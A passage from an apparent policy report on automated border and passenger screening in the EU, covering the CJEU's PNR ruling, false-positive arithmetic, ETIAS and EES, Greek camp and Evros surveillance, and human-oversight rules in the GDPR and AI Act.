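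The judges read the word "pre-determined" literally, as ruling out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or the weight of each criterion without human intervention or review. They reasoned that if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the official who reviews the match has nothing to check and the passenger cannot show a court that the result was discriminatory.

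Verfassungsblog (2023) calls the scope of this ban debatable. Suppose a unit trains a model on the bookings of past smugglers, freezes it, has a senior officer approve it and runs it unchanged for six months. The wording of the ban seems to allow this, because the model never alters itself. But the judges' reasons count against it if the model combines hundreds of weighted features, since a reviewer would see a score without an explanation. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the case, reads the ban as aimed at how units develop criteria, so it could cover the frozen model too. That reading fits the judgment better, because an officer who approves a model that nobody can interpret has not really set the criteria. A short list of factors that an official can read and explain would be allowed on either reading, even if a computer first suggested them.

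The CJEU also ruled that the criteria may not use characteristics such as race, religion, political opinion or health, or put people with those characteristics at a particular disadvantage through neutrally worded rules. For example, a rule that flags everyone flying to Jeddah during the hajj would select almost only Muslims, even though it doesn't mention religion. Criteria may use people's conduct when preparing for and taking a flight if police experience links that conduct to serious crime.

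Units must also consider evidence in the traveller's favour. If a rule counts a late cash payment against somebody, it should also allow for signs of an innocent trip, perhaps a return ticket and two small children on the same booking. The judges gave no examples and did not say how much weight such evidence should carry. Units must regularly revise their criteria in the light of experience to reduce false positives.

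A member of the unit has to review each match individually "by non-automated means". Each unit must have objective criteria for these reviews and keep records of them. It may pass a match to the police or another authority only if the review leaves grounds for reasonable suspicion. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authority must give preference to the reviewer's conclusion, whereas an officer prone to automation bias would tend to favour the software's.

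This answers the question of who set the categories more fully than American law does. People must set them in advance, in a form that others can understand. But the judges did not require anyone outside the police and the units to approve a rule before use, even though the software will apply it to millions of passengers. By contrast, when an authority asks a unit for one passenger's stored record, a court or an independent body must normally agree first.

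### Why most matches are wrong

The CJEU cited the Commission's review, which found that at least five out of six people the software identified in 2018 and 2019 turned out to be incorrect matches when checked. Such figures are hard to avoid.

Suppose a unit screens 100,000 passengers a day, roughly the traffic of a mid-sized European country, and ten of them are smuggling drugs. A rule flags eight of the ten. It also flags 0.5 per cent of the 99,990 other passengers, which is 500 people. The unit receives 508 matches, of which eight are correct:

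8 ÷ (8 + 500) = 1.6 per cent

The rule wrongly flags only 0.5 per cent of innocent passengers, but more than 98 per cent of its matches are false positives. Innocent passengers outnumber smugglers by almost 10,000 to one, so even this small error rate produces far more false matches than correct ones. Reducing false positives to five out of six matches would require an error rate of 0.04 per cent, or 40 innocent people flagged a day.

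Reviewers then check the 508 matches. At ten minutes each, this takes about 85 hours, or eleven people working eight-hour shifts. If they reject nine out of ten false positives and wrongly dismiss one smuggler, they pass 57 people to the police, of whom seven are smugglers and 50 are innocent. Nearly nine in ten of the people officers stop are therefore innocent, even though the reviewers rejected 89 per cent of the matches.

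Counting evidence in the traveller's favour would help. If it halved false positives but caused the unit to miss one more smuggler, the unit would receive 257 matches, seven of them correct. The correct share would rise only to 2.7 per cent, but officials would review the travel plans of 250 fewer innocent people a day.

The invented rule flags 0.51 per cent of passengers, which is close to the real share. In 2019 the software identified 0.59 per cent of passengers for further examination and units passed on 0.11 per cent, according to a letter from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Units therefore rejected about four in five of the software's matches, slightly fewer than the judges' figure implies.

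The judges' figure of five out of six is lower than the example's 98 per cent partly because it includes database matches, where the software searches for a particular wanted person or object. It also counts only the matches that reviewers rejected. The true share of mistakes is probably higher, because the figure leaves out people whom the unit referred to officers and the officers then cleared at the gate.

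The CJEU accepted this error rate because the system had found some passengers who presented a risk. But it added that the system's suitability "essentially depends" on the human review working properly.

### Reviewers who see only matches

That review could easily become a formality. With a database match, the reviewer can catch a mistaken identification by comparing the date of birth in the booking with the one in the police alert. A rule match offers no such check, because the passenger did buy a late ticket and pay in cash. The reviewer has the same unverified booking as the software, and if the passenger is unknown to the police, their files are likely to hold nothing useful. A 1.6 per cent chance of guilt is hard to call a reasonable suspicion, so the reviewer needs further evidence, which the record may not contain.

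The reviewer also does not see the 99,492 passengers whom the rule ignored, including two of the smugglers, and so cannot tell how many ordinary travellers pay late and in cash. Reviewers may not learn what happened to the people they referred to the authorities. The European Commission found that authorities in some states gave units little feedback, citing confidentiality, data protection and unfinished investigations. In one state, they argued that reporting back on individual cases would use personal data without a legal basis. Without feedback, a reviewer can repeat the same mistake for years. Reviewers also have an incentive to refer people, because letting a trafficker through could end a career, while sending an innocent person for questioning rarely will.

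The available figures partly answer this objection. Units rejected four in five matches in 2019, so reviewers were not approving everything. The Bundestag paper *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* reports that German software produced 207,409 database matches from about 153 million passengers in 2024, and that officials passed on roughly 90,000 of them after review. Lack of time does not seem to be the main obstacle either. heise's article *BKA* reports 93 posts at Germany's federal criminal police. If 93 people did nothing else for 1,600 hours a year, they could spend about 43 minutes on each database match.

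However, the German figure covers only database matches, and the EU figure combines database and rule matches. Both are good evidence that reviewers catch mistaken identities, but neither shows whether reviewers can tell which passengers flagged for something like a late booking are innocent. Units could settle this by publishing separate rejection rates for database and rule matches. They could also add a few randomly chosen passengers to the queue, much as a supervisor could plant false alerts for tower operators, and see whether reviewers reject more of them than of the real rule matches. Someone would then be reading the bookings of people no rule had flagged, so the unit should keep the sample small and delete it afterwards.

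Evidence on outcomes is just as incomplete. Heise reports that the German matches led to 1,525 arrests and 397 refusals of entry in 2024, and to police observation or other surveillance in several thousand other cases. But 67,059 of the cases that Germany passed on, about three-quarters, concerned objects the police were looking for, and nobody has evaluated what officers did about those cases.

### How states have applied the judgment

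Governments most disliked the ruling's limits on screening flights inside the EU. A state may screen all of these flights only while it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable, and only for a limited time. Otherwise it has to choose particular routes, travel patterns or airports and justify the choice. Agence Europe reported that the Czech presidency of the Council saw "strong operational reasons" to keep applying the directive to these flights, and that several delegations thought selecting flights had significant disadvantages. Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply* reports that members of the European Parliament complained in November 2022 that governments were trying to get round the judgment, while the Commission said governments wanted to comply.

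Nearly three years after the ruling, the European Data Protection Board found in its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) that some states had begun to adapt but that there was still "a substantial lack of implementation efforts", so the Parliament's worry was reasonable. The Board reminded states that they may no longer keep every passenger's data for five years. To keep a passenger's data beyond six months, they need objective evidence linking that passenger to terrorism or serious crime.

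Germany is one of the states that now screen only selected routes inside the EU, according to the preamble to the Bundestag's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025). Yet Germany processed the data of about 90 per cent of air passengers in 2024. Since a large share of German air traffic goes to other EU countries, the selection must be very broad, unless the percentage counts only passengers the law covers. The European Data Protection Board accepts that a small country with few airports may end up screening practically all its EU flights, if it has assessed each one. A government could read that as permission to write many short assessments and keep screening as many flights as before.

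On paper, the judgment is stronger on accountability for results. Units must keep records of their processing, and the data protection officer must have access to the criteria. Authorities may initially withhold the criteria from a passenger, but the passenger must be able to understand how they work well enough to decide whether to sue. In court, the judges must be able to examine the criteria, and so must the passenger, unless authorities withhold them because of a threat to state security. This is a sensible compromise between secrecy and the right to a remedy, though it does not help passengers who never learn that a rule was involved. American travellers have no equivalent for screening rules.

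Catherine Forget, who represented the Ligue, calls the EU's judges a "bulwark" in *A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation* (2025). But courts can act only when someone brings a case, and between cases the public depends on statistics. *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (2016) requires states to report at least how many passengers' data they collected and exchanged and how many people they identified for further examination. They need not report how many matches reviewers rejected, how many searches found nothing or how many rules are in use.

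### ETIAS and its risk indicators

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) would screen visitors who do not need a visa, such as Britons, before they travel. They would fill in an online form and pay €20 for permission to visit 30 European countries, according to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*.

ETIAS is not yet running. The EU had planned to launch it in the last quarter of 2026, but in August *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (Euronews, 2026) reported that it had been delayed indefinitely. *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (Corry, 2026) reported in mid-October that there was still no launch date and the application portal was closed. It traced the delay to the Entry/Exit System, the EU's new register of border crossings. No new date appears to have been set by early December.

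Under the 2018 regulation that created ETIAS, software will compare each application with police and border databases, a dedicated watchlist and "specific risk indicators". An indicator may combine an age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education and type of job. It may not be based on race, ethnic origin or religion, or on sex or age alone.

These ETIAS indicators describe who travellers are, whereas PNR criteria can describe how they booked and travelled. A traveller can pay by card next time but cannot easily change nationality or home town. *Ligue des droits humains* did not rule on ETIAS, but its reasoning rests on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which also binds ETIAS. An indicator built around nationality and city could easily put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, so a legal challenge seems likely once the system starts.

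The regulation names who writes the indicators. The Commission first specifies the security, illegal immigration or epidemic risks, using statistics and evidence from member states. The ETIAS Central Unit, part of the EU's border agency Frontex, then turns those risks into indicators, assesses them before use, evaluates them afterwards and deletes those that do not work. It must consult a Screening Board of representatives from the national ETIAS units, Frontex and Europol. A separate Fundamental Rights Guidance Board, whose members come mostly from data protection and rights bodies, appraises the effects on rights. Both boards only advise, so the Central Unit could adopt an indicator that the rights experts opposed. The public can still find out which office is answerable for an indicator, whereas CBP has not made this possible for the labels its towers use.

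The system automatically authorises an application that matches nothing. After a match, the Central Unit has up to 12 hours to check that the applicant's details correspond to it. If they do, the responsible country's national unit examines the application by hand. The unit may ask for documents or an interview, but it must not refuse anyone automatically because of a risk indicator. It normally has four days to decide, or longer if it asks for more information. A refused applicant receives the grounds for refusal and can appeal in the country that refused the application.

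The applicant can therefore take part before the software's output takes effect, which air passengers cannot do under the PNR Directive. A letter from an employer or a return ticket gives the reviewer evidence that the software never had. The review has the same weakness as under the PNR rules, because reviewers will see only the applications that the software has flagged, and an approval that goes wrong may embarrass them more than a refusal.

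### The Entry/Exit System's list of overstayers

The Entry/Exit System (EES) replaces passport stamps with a digital record of each time a non-EU national on a short stay enters, leaves or is refused entry. Border posts also record each traveller's face, fingerprints and passport details. Short stays are limited to 90 days in any 180-day period. The system began operating on 12 October 2025 in 29 countries and was due to be fully operational on 10 April 2026, according to EIG Law's *EU Entry/Exit System Goes Live on April 10, 2026*.

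Software calculates how long each visitor may remain. If that time runs out and the system has no record of an exit, it adds the person to a list of overstayers that national authorities can consult, without an official reviewing the case first. The EU's lawmakers publicly defined the category in numerical terms, so there is no profile to dispute and hardly anything for a person to judge. Because lawmakers set the category themselves, the list is better in that respect than any PNR rule.

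The weak point of the EU's Entry/Exit System is missing exit records. A visitor who arrives on 1 June and leaves on 10 July has broken no rule, but if the border post fails to register her exit, the software will list her as an overstayer from 30 August. The International's *EU Entry/Exit System Set for April 9 Launch* reports that states may temporarily suspend or ease certain checks to prevent long queues, particularly in summer. An exit is still recorded if the post skips only the fingerprints, but if it skips registration, everyone who leaves that day may later appear to have stayed.

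Even small gaps in exit records could put many people on the list of overstayers by mistake. If 5 million people visit, 1 per cent of them overstay and border posts miss 1 per cent of the exits of everyone else, the list would contain 50,000 real overstayers and 49,500 people who left on time.

The EES regulation lets people have their names removed from the list of overstayers if they prove an error, or show that an emergency such as a serious illness kept them from leaving. The burden of proof falls on travellers, who may first learn of the listing at their next border crossing and may no longer have a boarding pass from the previous summer. It would be better for an official to look for other evidence of departure, such as an airline's record, before anyone refuses entry because of the list. The listing takes effect when entry is refused, so a check just before then would still come in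 time.

Errors in the list could also affect people who have never visited Europe. Under the ETIAS regulation, the Commission may identify risks from EES statistics that show unusually high rates of overstaying among a particular group of travellers. If most visitors of one nationality leave through a ferry port that often fails to record exits, their recorded overstay rate will be too high, and the Central Unit could write an indicator that flags new applicants from the same country. An official reviewing their applications would see a pattern backed by official statistics and have no reason to suspect the port. The Central Unit could catch the mistake by checking, before it adopts an indicator, whether the group's missing exits cluster at a few border posts.

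## Automated surveillance at Greek camps and the Evros border

Greece is one of the EU's most eager buyers of detection systems used on the ground. Its migration ministry watches asylum camps with cameras and drones, and its police run towers along the Evros, the river that forms most of the land border with Turkey. The EU has paid for much of this. The main complaint in Greece is about what officers do after the system has correctly found someone, whereas critics of the American towers mostly complain that the towers miss people.

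### Centaur and Hyperion

Centaur is the ministry's security system for the closed camps on the islands of Lesvos, Chios, Samos, Leros and Kos. According to the Hellenic Data Protection Authority, Greece's privacy regulator, Centaur combines cameras and drones with algorithms that analyse movement and behaviour. Hyperion controls the camp gates, where residents, staff and aid workers scan a card and a fingerprint to enter or leave.

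Karamanidou (2024) wrote *Surveillance technologies at European borders* for the Border Violence Monitoring Network, a coalition that campaigns against abuses at borders, but most of its technical facts come from government tender papers and ministry documents. Hyperion also records what food, medical care and money residents receive, and where they go when they leave. At Fylakio, a camp near the Evros where the ministry was piloting Centaur in 2023, alerts and images go to a local control room, a control centre in Athens and other bodies such as the police.

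Hyperion only has to match a card to a fingerprint, while Centaur has to pick out behaviour, and official descriptions of that behaviour vary. Planning papers described drones that would detect "unlawful behaviour of individuals or groups" where people assemble and would assess cases "without human intervention". The ministry left the AI functions out of its calls for tender, but they reappear in later descriptions. A ministry official told reporters for EUobserver's *Smart Fortress Europe* that an algorithm centres the cameras on "commotion" and alerts the ministry and the camp's control room.

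A lawful, peaceful protest may look much like the start of a riot. After the Hamas attacks of October 2023, hundreds of asylum seekers on Samos protested against Israel's response. Eyewitnesses said that a drone hovered over them, the gates between sections of the camp locked almost at once, and the authorities arrested five people. It is unclear whether software or a guard raised the alarm, though a guard could easily have noticed hundreds of protesters without software. A former senior migration official defended the new camps as safe, in contrast to the "lawless situation" before.

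Anonymous sources close to the asylum process also suggested that behaviour the cameras flag could count against a person's asylum claim. That would be the most serious consequence of a false positive, but no documented case supports the suggestion.

### The data protection decision

The authority learned of Centaur at the end of 2021 and investigated both systems. In February 2022 the digital rights group Homo Digitalis, the refugee aid organisation HIAS, a third organisation and the legal scholar Niovi Vavoula filed a joint complaint, according to HIAS's *The Hellenic Data Protection Authority Fines the Ministry of Migration and Asylum* (2024).

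Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an organisation planning a risky use of personal data must first write an impact assessment that describes the use, explains why it is necessary and sets out how the organisation will reduce the risks. In April 2024 the authority found that the ministry's assessments were "substantially incomplete and limited in scope" and that the ministry had not cooperated with the investigation. It fined the ministry €175,000 and gave it three months to comply with the law. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that €100,000 of the fine was for failing to make a comprehensive assessment before buying and installing the systems, which leaves €75,000 for the lack of cooperation.

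According to Karamanidou's account of the ruling, the ministry had supplied no assessment of how the behaviour analysis would affect people. It had also failed to sign timely agreements with the contractors that handle the data, including the company flying the drones. Camp residents received privacy information only in Greek and English, in legal language. The missing assessment matters most for human control, because it was the obvious place for an official to record which behaviour the software looks for and how often it is wrong.

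HIAS calls the fine the largest ever imposed on a Greek public body, but it equals about 0.01 per cent of the €1.6 billion that Greece has secured from EU home affairs funds for 2021 to 2027. In early 2025 Christos Kalloniatis, a member of the authority's board, told EUobserver that the ministry had responded and that the authority was reviewing its answers. The authority does not appear to have published a conclusion since.

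### What the Evros towers detect

The oldest towers, in the north, date from around 2012 and carry day and thermal cameras. In November 2021 the police extended the system south with ten more pylons, which also carry ground radar and laser rangefinders. The extension covers up to 15 kilometres of Turkish territory. The EU paid 75 per cent of its €15 million cost, according to DW's *Is Greece failing to use EU-funded border surveillance?* (2022).

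According to the tender papers that Karamanidou read, the system raises an alert when it detects a "target", meaning a person or a vehicle. An operator in one of four local centres, who can steer the cameras with a joystick, turns the alert into an "incident" and grades it as high, medium or low risk. The police or border guard then have to act. Data also go to two regional centres and a national one in Athens. The police keep images for seven days and other data, including data on targets, for six months.

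The method the software uses to tell a person from anything else is not public. An Associated Press report in the Greek Herald, *New digital barriers aim to deter migrants from entering EU illegally*, mentions AI analysis that flags "suspicious movement". A senior official told EUobserver that the system can distinguish somebody carrying a weapon from somebody with a fishing rod. But Karamanidou found little evidence that fully automated recognition was in use on the Evros. Space Hellas, the contractor for the extension, would not tell DW whether the system it delivered matches the specification.

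AlgorithmWatch's *Greece is planning a €40m automated surveillance system* (2023) states that thermal cameras cannot count people exactly or even tell them from animals. The claim about animals is too strong, because software can often tell them apart in thermal images at moderate range. The doubt about counting is better founded. A Greek minister said that the authorities had stopped 36,000 people from entering in August 2022 alone, and later that the towers had helped to produce the year's deterrence figures. Someone who approached the river on five nights could be counted five times in such a total.

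Greece is now copying the system at its borders with North Macedonia and Albania to stop people leaving for western Europe. Solomon's *Greece a testing ground for smart surveillance technologies* (2025) reports that the new system should be fully operational in 2027. The tender files set a 15-day limit for keeping daytime footage but no explicit limit for thermal images. In September 2026 the police were also preparing a €4.6 million purchase of drones and ground robots, chiefly for the Evros, according to Madata.GR's *Νέα «ασπίδα» στον Έβρο με σμήνος από drones και ρομποτικά συστήματα* (2026).

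### After an accurate alert

A police record obtained by EUobserver describes a border tower working as its buyers intended. On a winter morning in 2022, a group crossed the Evros in an inflatable boat and hid in the vegetation on the Greek side. The system had been tracking them since before they left Turkey, and after it raised an alert, a special police unit ambushed them. EUobserver does not report what happened to them afterwards.

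By law, anyone who reaches Greece and asks for asylum is entitled to have the claim examined. In a pushback, officers force people back across the border without giving them that chance. In January 2025 the European Court of Human Rights found "strong indications" that Greece had practised pushbacks systematically. FRA (2026), the EU's fundamental rights agency, reports that Greece's human rights commission recorded 52 summary returns in 2024, 35 of them in the Evros region, and that two-thirds of the Evros cases involved violence. Νιάρχου (2026), in *Καλά κρατούν οι παραβιάσεις στα ελληνικά σύνορα*, reports a count of at least 359 pushbacks in two years. The people who compiled that count attribute the recent fall in recorded cases partly to organisations being less able to record them.

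The evidence that detections guide pushbacks is much weaker. Some people who say they were pushed back described officers checking the Turkish bank with binoculars beforehand, and two mentioned drones. Karamanidou thinks the technology makes pushbacks easier but concedes that its precise effect is hard to establish. Evidence is difficult to gather because the riverbank is a military zone and people seldom know what detected them.

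The most suggestive link between tower alerts and expulsions is at Tychero, where border guards host one of the four centres that receive the alerts. In Solomon's *100 Days* (2026), an Afghan and an Iranian refugee say that guards held them at Tychero's border guard station for 100 days from the autumn of 2022 and made them ferry other migrants back to Turkey at night. If their accounts are true, officers there were receiving alerts about arrivals and expelling people in the same months. This does not show that any particular alert led to an expulsion. The largest groups the two men described had apparently come by road from Thessaloniki, where police can find people without the towers.

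Greece disputes such accounts and maintains that it follows international law. The Greek police did not answer Solomon's questions. However, LBC reports that Frontex's Fundamental Rights Office, an independent investigator within the EU border agency, found that 10 to 20 masked non-EU nationals had acted on Greek officers' orders in a 2023 incident on the Evros. Greek Reporter's *Report Alleges Greek Police Used Masked Migrants to Carry Out Border Pushbacks* (2026) describes a guard's testimony that his superiors told him in 2020 to find "boatmen" for this work. As a defendant, he had a reason to blame his superiors, but he and the refugees describe the same method.

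An alert can also keep people from reaching Greece. Greek and Turkish officials confirmed to EUobserver that Greek officers often give the Turkish authorities the coordinates of people detected on the Turkish side, and that Greek patrols step in if they do not act. Jonas Grimheden, Frontex's fundamental rights officer, warned that such technology may prevent people from exercising their right to seek asylum. Stopping people this way is harder to challenge in court than a pushback, because Greece never has them in its custody and can argue that it is only asking a neighbour to police its own side of the river.

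### The group near Kissari

A case from the summer of 2022 resembles the American deaths more closely. A group of 38 Syrians and Palestinians said they had been stranded for weeks on an islet in the Evros, near the village of Kissari. Supporters sent the police their GPS coordinates, and in July the European Court of Human Rights told Greece to rescue them. The police replied that they had searched with every suitable technical means and found nobody. The group said a young girl died while they waited, but Greek officials questioned this account.

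A pylon stood less than two kilometres from the location the group had shared. DW compared the distance and terrain with the published specifications and concluded that the system should have been able to detect the group. The minister responsible told parliament that it held no data showing people on the islet. Greek authorities finally collected the group on 15 August and said the islet was on Turkish territory.

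As with the American deaths, outsiders cannot tell whether the towers missed the group or somebody failed to act on an alert. The police's stored data on targets could have shown which happened, but no check of that data appears to have become public.

### What Frontex can see and do

Frontex has officers on the Evros, but told DW that it had no direct access to the towers. It receives their information only through the national centre in Athens. Karamanidou reports that Greek authorities do not normally let Frontex's fundamental rights monitors observe operations along the river. Frontex can investigate a complaint, but it therefore cannot compare the complaint with what the towers recorded unless Greek authorities supply the data.

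Frontex's executive director can suspend or end operations in a country over serious rights violations. Frontex confirms that he did not use this power anywhere in 2025. In April 2025, Grimheden argued that withdrawing from Greece would remove the oversight Frontex provides, and that the alternative was to ask the European Commission to take legal action (Daily Sabah, 2025). The argument has some force, but it would be stronger if his monitors could reach the river. Frontex has also threatened to stop co-funding some Greek coast guard vessels (The Press Project; *POLITICO*), but that threat concerns the sea border and does not affect the towers.

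### Whether control over detection can help

A senior Greek official told EUobserver that human officers still decide how to act. This is less reassuring on the Evros than in most debates about automation, because the allegations there are about the officers.

Suppose an operator receives an alert, correctly identifies six people on the thermal image who have just landed, and sends the nearest patrol. The patrol might take them to Fylakio for registration, where they can claim asylum, or illegally put them in a boat back to Turkey. Everything before the patrol arrives is the same in both cases, so a more accurate classifier, a second reviewer or more time to review the image would not prevent the illegal return. The image also cannot show whether any of them needs protection, which officers can learn only by letting them speak.

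Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can fully control a system and use it for a bad purpose, so on their account a pushback can happen under full human control. One could reply that the towers and patrols ought to respond to the right to asylum, among other reasons, and that a pushback therefore shows a loss of control. But then "control" would just mean obeying the law, and a superior who ordered the pushback could claim in his defence that he had lost control of his own men.

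Control over detection can still help in two ways. Greece could forbid operators to send coordinates to Turkey except for a rescue. It could also use the alerts as evidence when investigating possible pushbacks. Each alert has a time and a place, and the police register each person they bring to Fylakio. If the towers detected 200 people landing in a month and the police registered 120, somebody would have to account for the other 80. Some would have slipped past the patrols or turned back, and the software would have counted others twice, so the gap would not prove a pushback. But it would give an investigator dates and locations to check against phone data and witness accounts.

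This would mean keeping images for longer than seven days, with some loss of privacy for everyone who lives near the river. It would also need a reviewer outside the police. The migration ministry has a fundamental rights officer, but in March 2026 that officer declined to investigate alleged abuses involving EU-funded coast guard vessels, citing limited jurisdiction, according to the Greek Council for Refugees' *News from the field* (2026).

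The European Commission told DW that it can refuse to reimburse spending that breaches fundamental rights, and the European Ombudsman has urged it to set criteria for when it will withhold money. Giving Frontex's rights monitors access to the alert log would be a modest condition for a system that the EU mostly paid for, though the log would not cover people whom officers drive to the river from Thessaloniki.

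## EU law on human oversight and automated decisions

Two sets of EU rules govern human involvement in automated systems. Data protection law restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, will require companies and public authorities to ensure that people can oversee high-risk AI systems. For border and police uses, these duties do not begin until December 2027. Data protection law already applies to Greece's towers and camp cameras when they record identifiable people, and the AI Act will probably cover many of the towers and cameras.

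### Decisions by machine alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards.

When police handle data to prevent or investigate crime, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 applies instead. Its Article 11 is stricter on paper, because only a law, not consent or a contract, can justify a fully automated decision that harms someone. That law must at least let the person obtain human intervention. The directive also forbids profiling that discriminates on grounds such as ethnic origin or religion.

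The word "solely" weakens both articles, because an authority could avoid them by having an official approve every automated decision. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a human review counts only if it is more than "a token gesture" and the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. This is close to Roff and Moyes's premise that pressing a button in response to a computer's indication is not meaningful control.

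Both articles also let a parliament authorise fully automated decisions as long as the person can ask for human intervention afterwards. A traveller whom guards have already turned away may have to ask from another country, when it is too late for a human to stop the decision from taking effect.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on who makes the decision when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German company, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA about her score. The company gave her the score and an outline of its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that it only supplied information to lenders, who made the decisions.

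The judges held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could not have obtained an explanation from either company, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA could reply that it had decided nothing.

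The case concerned a private loan, but the judges read the word "decision" broadly, and the police directive uses the same word. On this reasoning, whether a software output counts as a decision depends on how often officials follow it. The units that screen airline bookings reject most of their software's matches, so a match alone is probably not a decision. The Entry/Exit System's list of overstayers is less clear, because software adds the names without review. If guards refuse entry to nearly everyone on the list, the listing looks like the decision. However, EU lawmakers created the list by regulation, so the exception for decisions authorised by law may well cover it.

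A tower alert fits the EU rules on automated decisions badly. Data protection law covers information about identifiable people, and a warm shape several miles away may not count as an identifiable person until a patrol reaches it. Unlike a credit score, the alert also makes no prediction about the person. An operator who sends a patrol after nearly every alert draws strongly on the software, but a court would still have to accept that sending a patrol is a decision that significantly affects the person.

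### Which uses are high-risk

The AI Act avoids some of these difficulties because its rules depend on what a system is for, whether or not anyone has yet made a decision. An annex lists the high-risk uses. For migration and border control, they are lie detectors and similar tools, software that assesses the risk a traveller poses, software that helps officials examine asylum, visa and residence applications, and systems that detect, recognise or identify people, except for checks on travel documents. The policing list covers lie detectors, profiling during investigations, and software that assesses evidence or the risk that someone will offend or become a victim. The Act bans software that predicts from profiling alone whether a person will commit a crime.

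The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets the list. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* reports that the Commission took comments until 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The final version does not appear to have come out by early December. The guidelines will not bind courts, but supervisors are likely to start from them.

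In the draft, the European Commission takes the view that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system, since it cannot change what the system is for. High-risk systems must have human oversight, so having it cannot be a reason to treat a system as low-risk. This directly contradicts the reasoning DHS used to exempt its towers.

A company can still exempt a listed system if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has finished, looks for patterns in past decisions or prepares material for an assessment. Systems that profile people never qualify. The company decides for itself whether a system is exempt, but it must document its reasons and register the system. It also can't avoid high-risk status by splitting a product into parts. In the draft's example, AI calculates overstay rates by route and season, and an ordinary rule engine applies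 those rates to named travellers. The combined system is high-risk, although neither part is high-risk alone.

This example is very close to the risk indicators planned for ETIAS. If a statistician worked out the same rates in a spreadsheet, the Act would not apply because no AI would be involved, although the applicant's experience would be identical. The Act may also not cover the screening of airline bookings, since the simple, explainable rules that *Ligue des droits humains* allows may not count as AI.

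The draft also makes some odd distinctions. Software that reads number plates and flags cars whose journeys took unusually long is high-risk if the alert concerns a named traveller, but not if it sends the vehicle for a technical inspection, even if guards then routinely check the passengers too. This could tempt a police force to describe its alerts as being about cars. The US Border Patrol's programme would be hard to describe that way, because its purpose is to find drivers worth searching.

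For camps such as those on the Greek islands, the draft treats a system as high-risk if it detects or tracks identified people and alerts staff. A system that detects only a crowd surge or a loud disturbance is outside the border category. The draft also generally leaves out police software that flags unusual behaviour such as running or raised arms. Centaur's reported alert for "commotion" could therefore not count as high-risk, though the rest of Centaur might still be covered if its cameras track individuals.

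### Who must do what under Article 14

Most of the duty of human oversight in Article 14 of the Act falls on the provider, the company that develops a system or puts its name on it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that this applies to providers established outside the EU, so an American or Israeli manufacturer that sells towers to Greece has the same duties as a Greek one.

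According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it with a stop button or something similar. These requirements apply as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

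These provisions require the provider to make oversight possible, but actual oversight depends on the deployer, the Act's word for the organisation that uses the system. Under Article 26, a border police force must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and normally keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Article 27 requires public authorities to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must cover who is likely to be harmed and how oversight will work.

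Authority may be the hardest of these to secure. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the Act, argues that people do not really have authority if their manager reviews each override as an exception. A border post could give its officers every formal power listed in Article 14 and still, through its paperwork, teach them to accept the system's output.

Neither article sets a minimum time for considering an alert, a maximum number of alerts per operator or a requirement for a second source of information. A force with half its posts vacant could argue that it has trained the operators it does have. A supervisor could answer that an operator too busy to examine alerts has no effective oversight and lacks the required support. The supervisor's argument seems right, but a regulator or court would have to accept it.

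### Two people for a biometric match

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, which recognises people by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database, typically from a distance and without their taking part. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

The value of this check depends on whether the two reviewers work "separately". Suppose facial recognition produces 1,000 wrong matches and the first reviewer rejects 90 per cent of them, leaving 100. An equally good second reviewer who looks afresh would leave ten, while one who follows the first reviewer's approval would leave all 100. The actual result would fall somewhere between, because two people looking at the same blurred photograph tend to make the same mistake. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble allows both reviewers to come from one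 organisation and one of them to be the system's operator, according to the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

The two-person rule has a wide exception: it does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police chief cannot waive the rule alone, but each parliament can pass a law that waives it for its own forces. The stated reason for the rule is that a wrong match can have serious consequences. Those consequences are gravest when the people acting on the match can arrest or deport somebody, so the exception is open to the authorities that most need the rule.

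The rule also does not cover most of the systems used to screen travellers, such as name matches against a watchlist or rules that look for late bookings. It probably does not cover the gates of the Greek camps either, because they only confirm a resident's claimed identity.

EU law further restricts police use of live facial recognition in publicly accessible places, allowing it only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime. According to the European Commission, a border crossing point is not publicly accessible, but a forest near the border normally is. A tower in the forest that compared faces with a police database would therefore be more tightly restricted than a camera above the passport queue.

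### The closed register and the security exclusion

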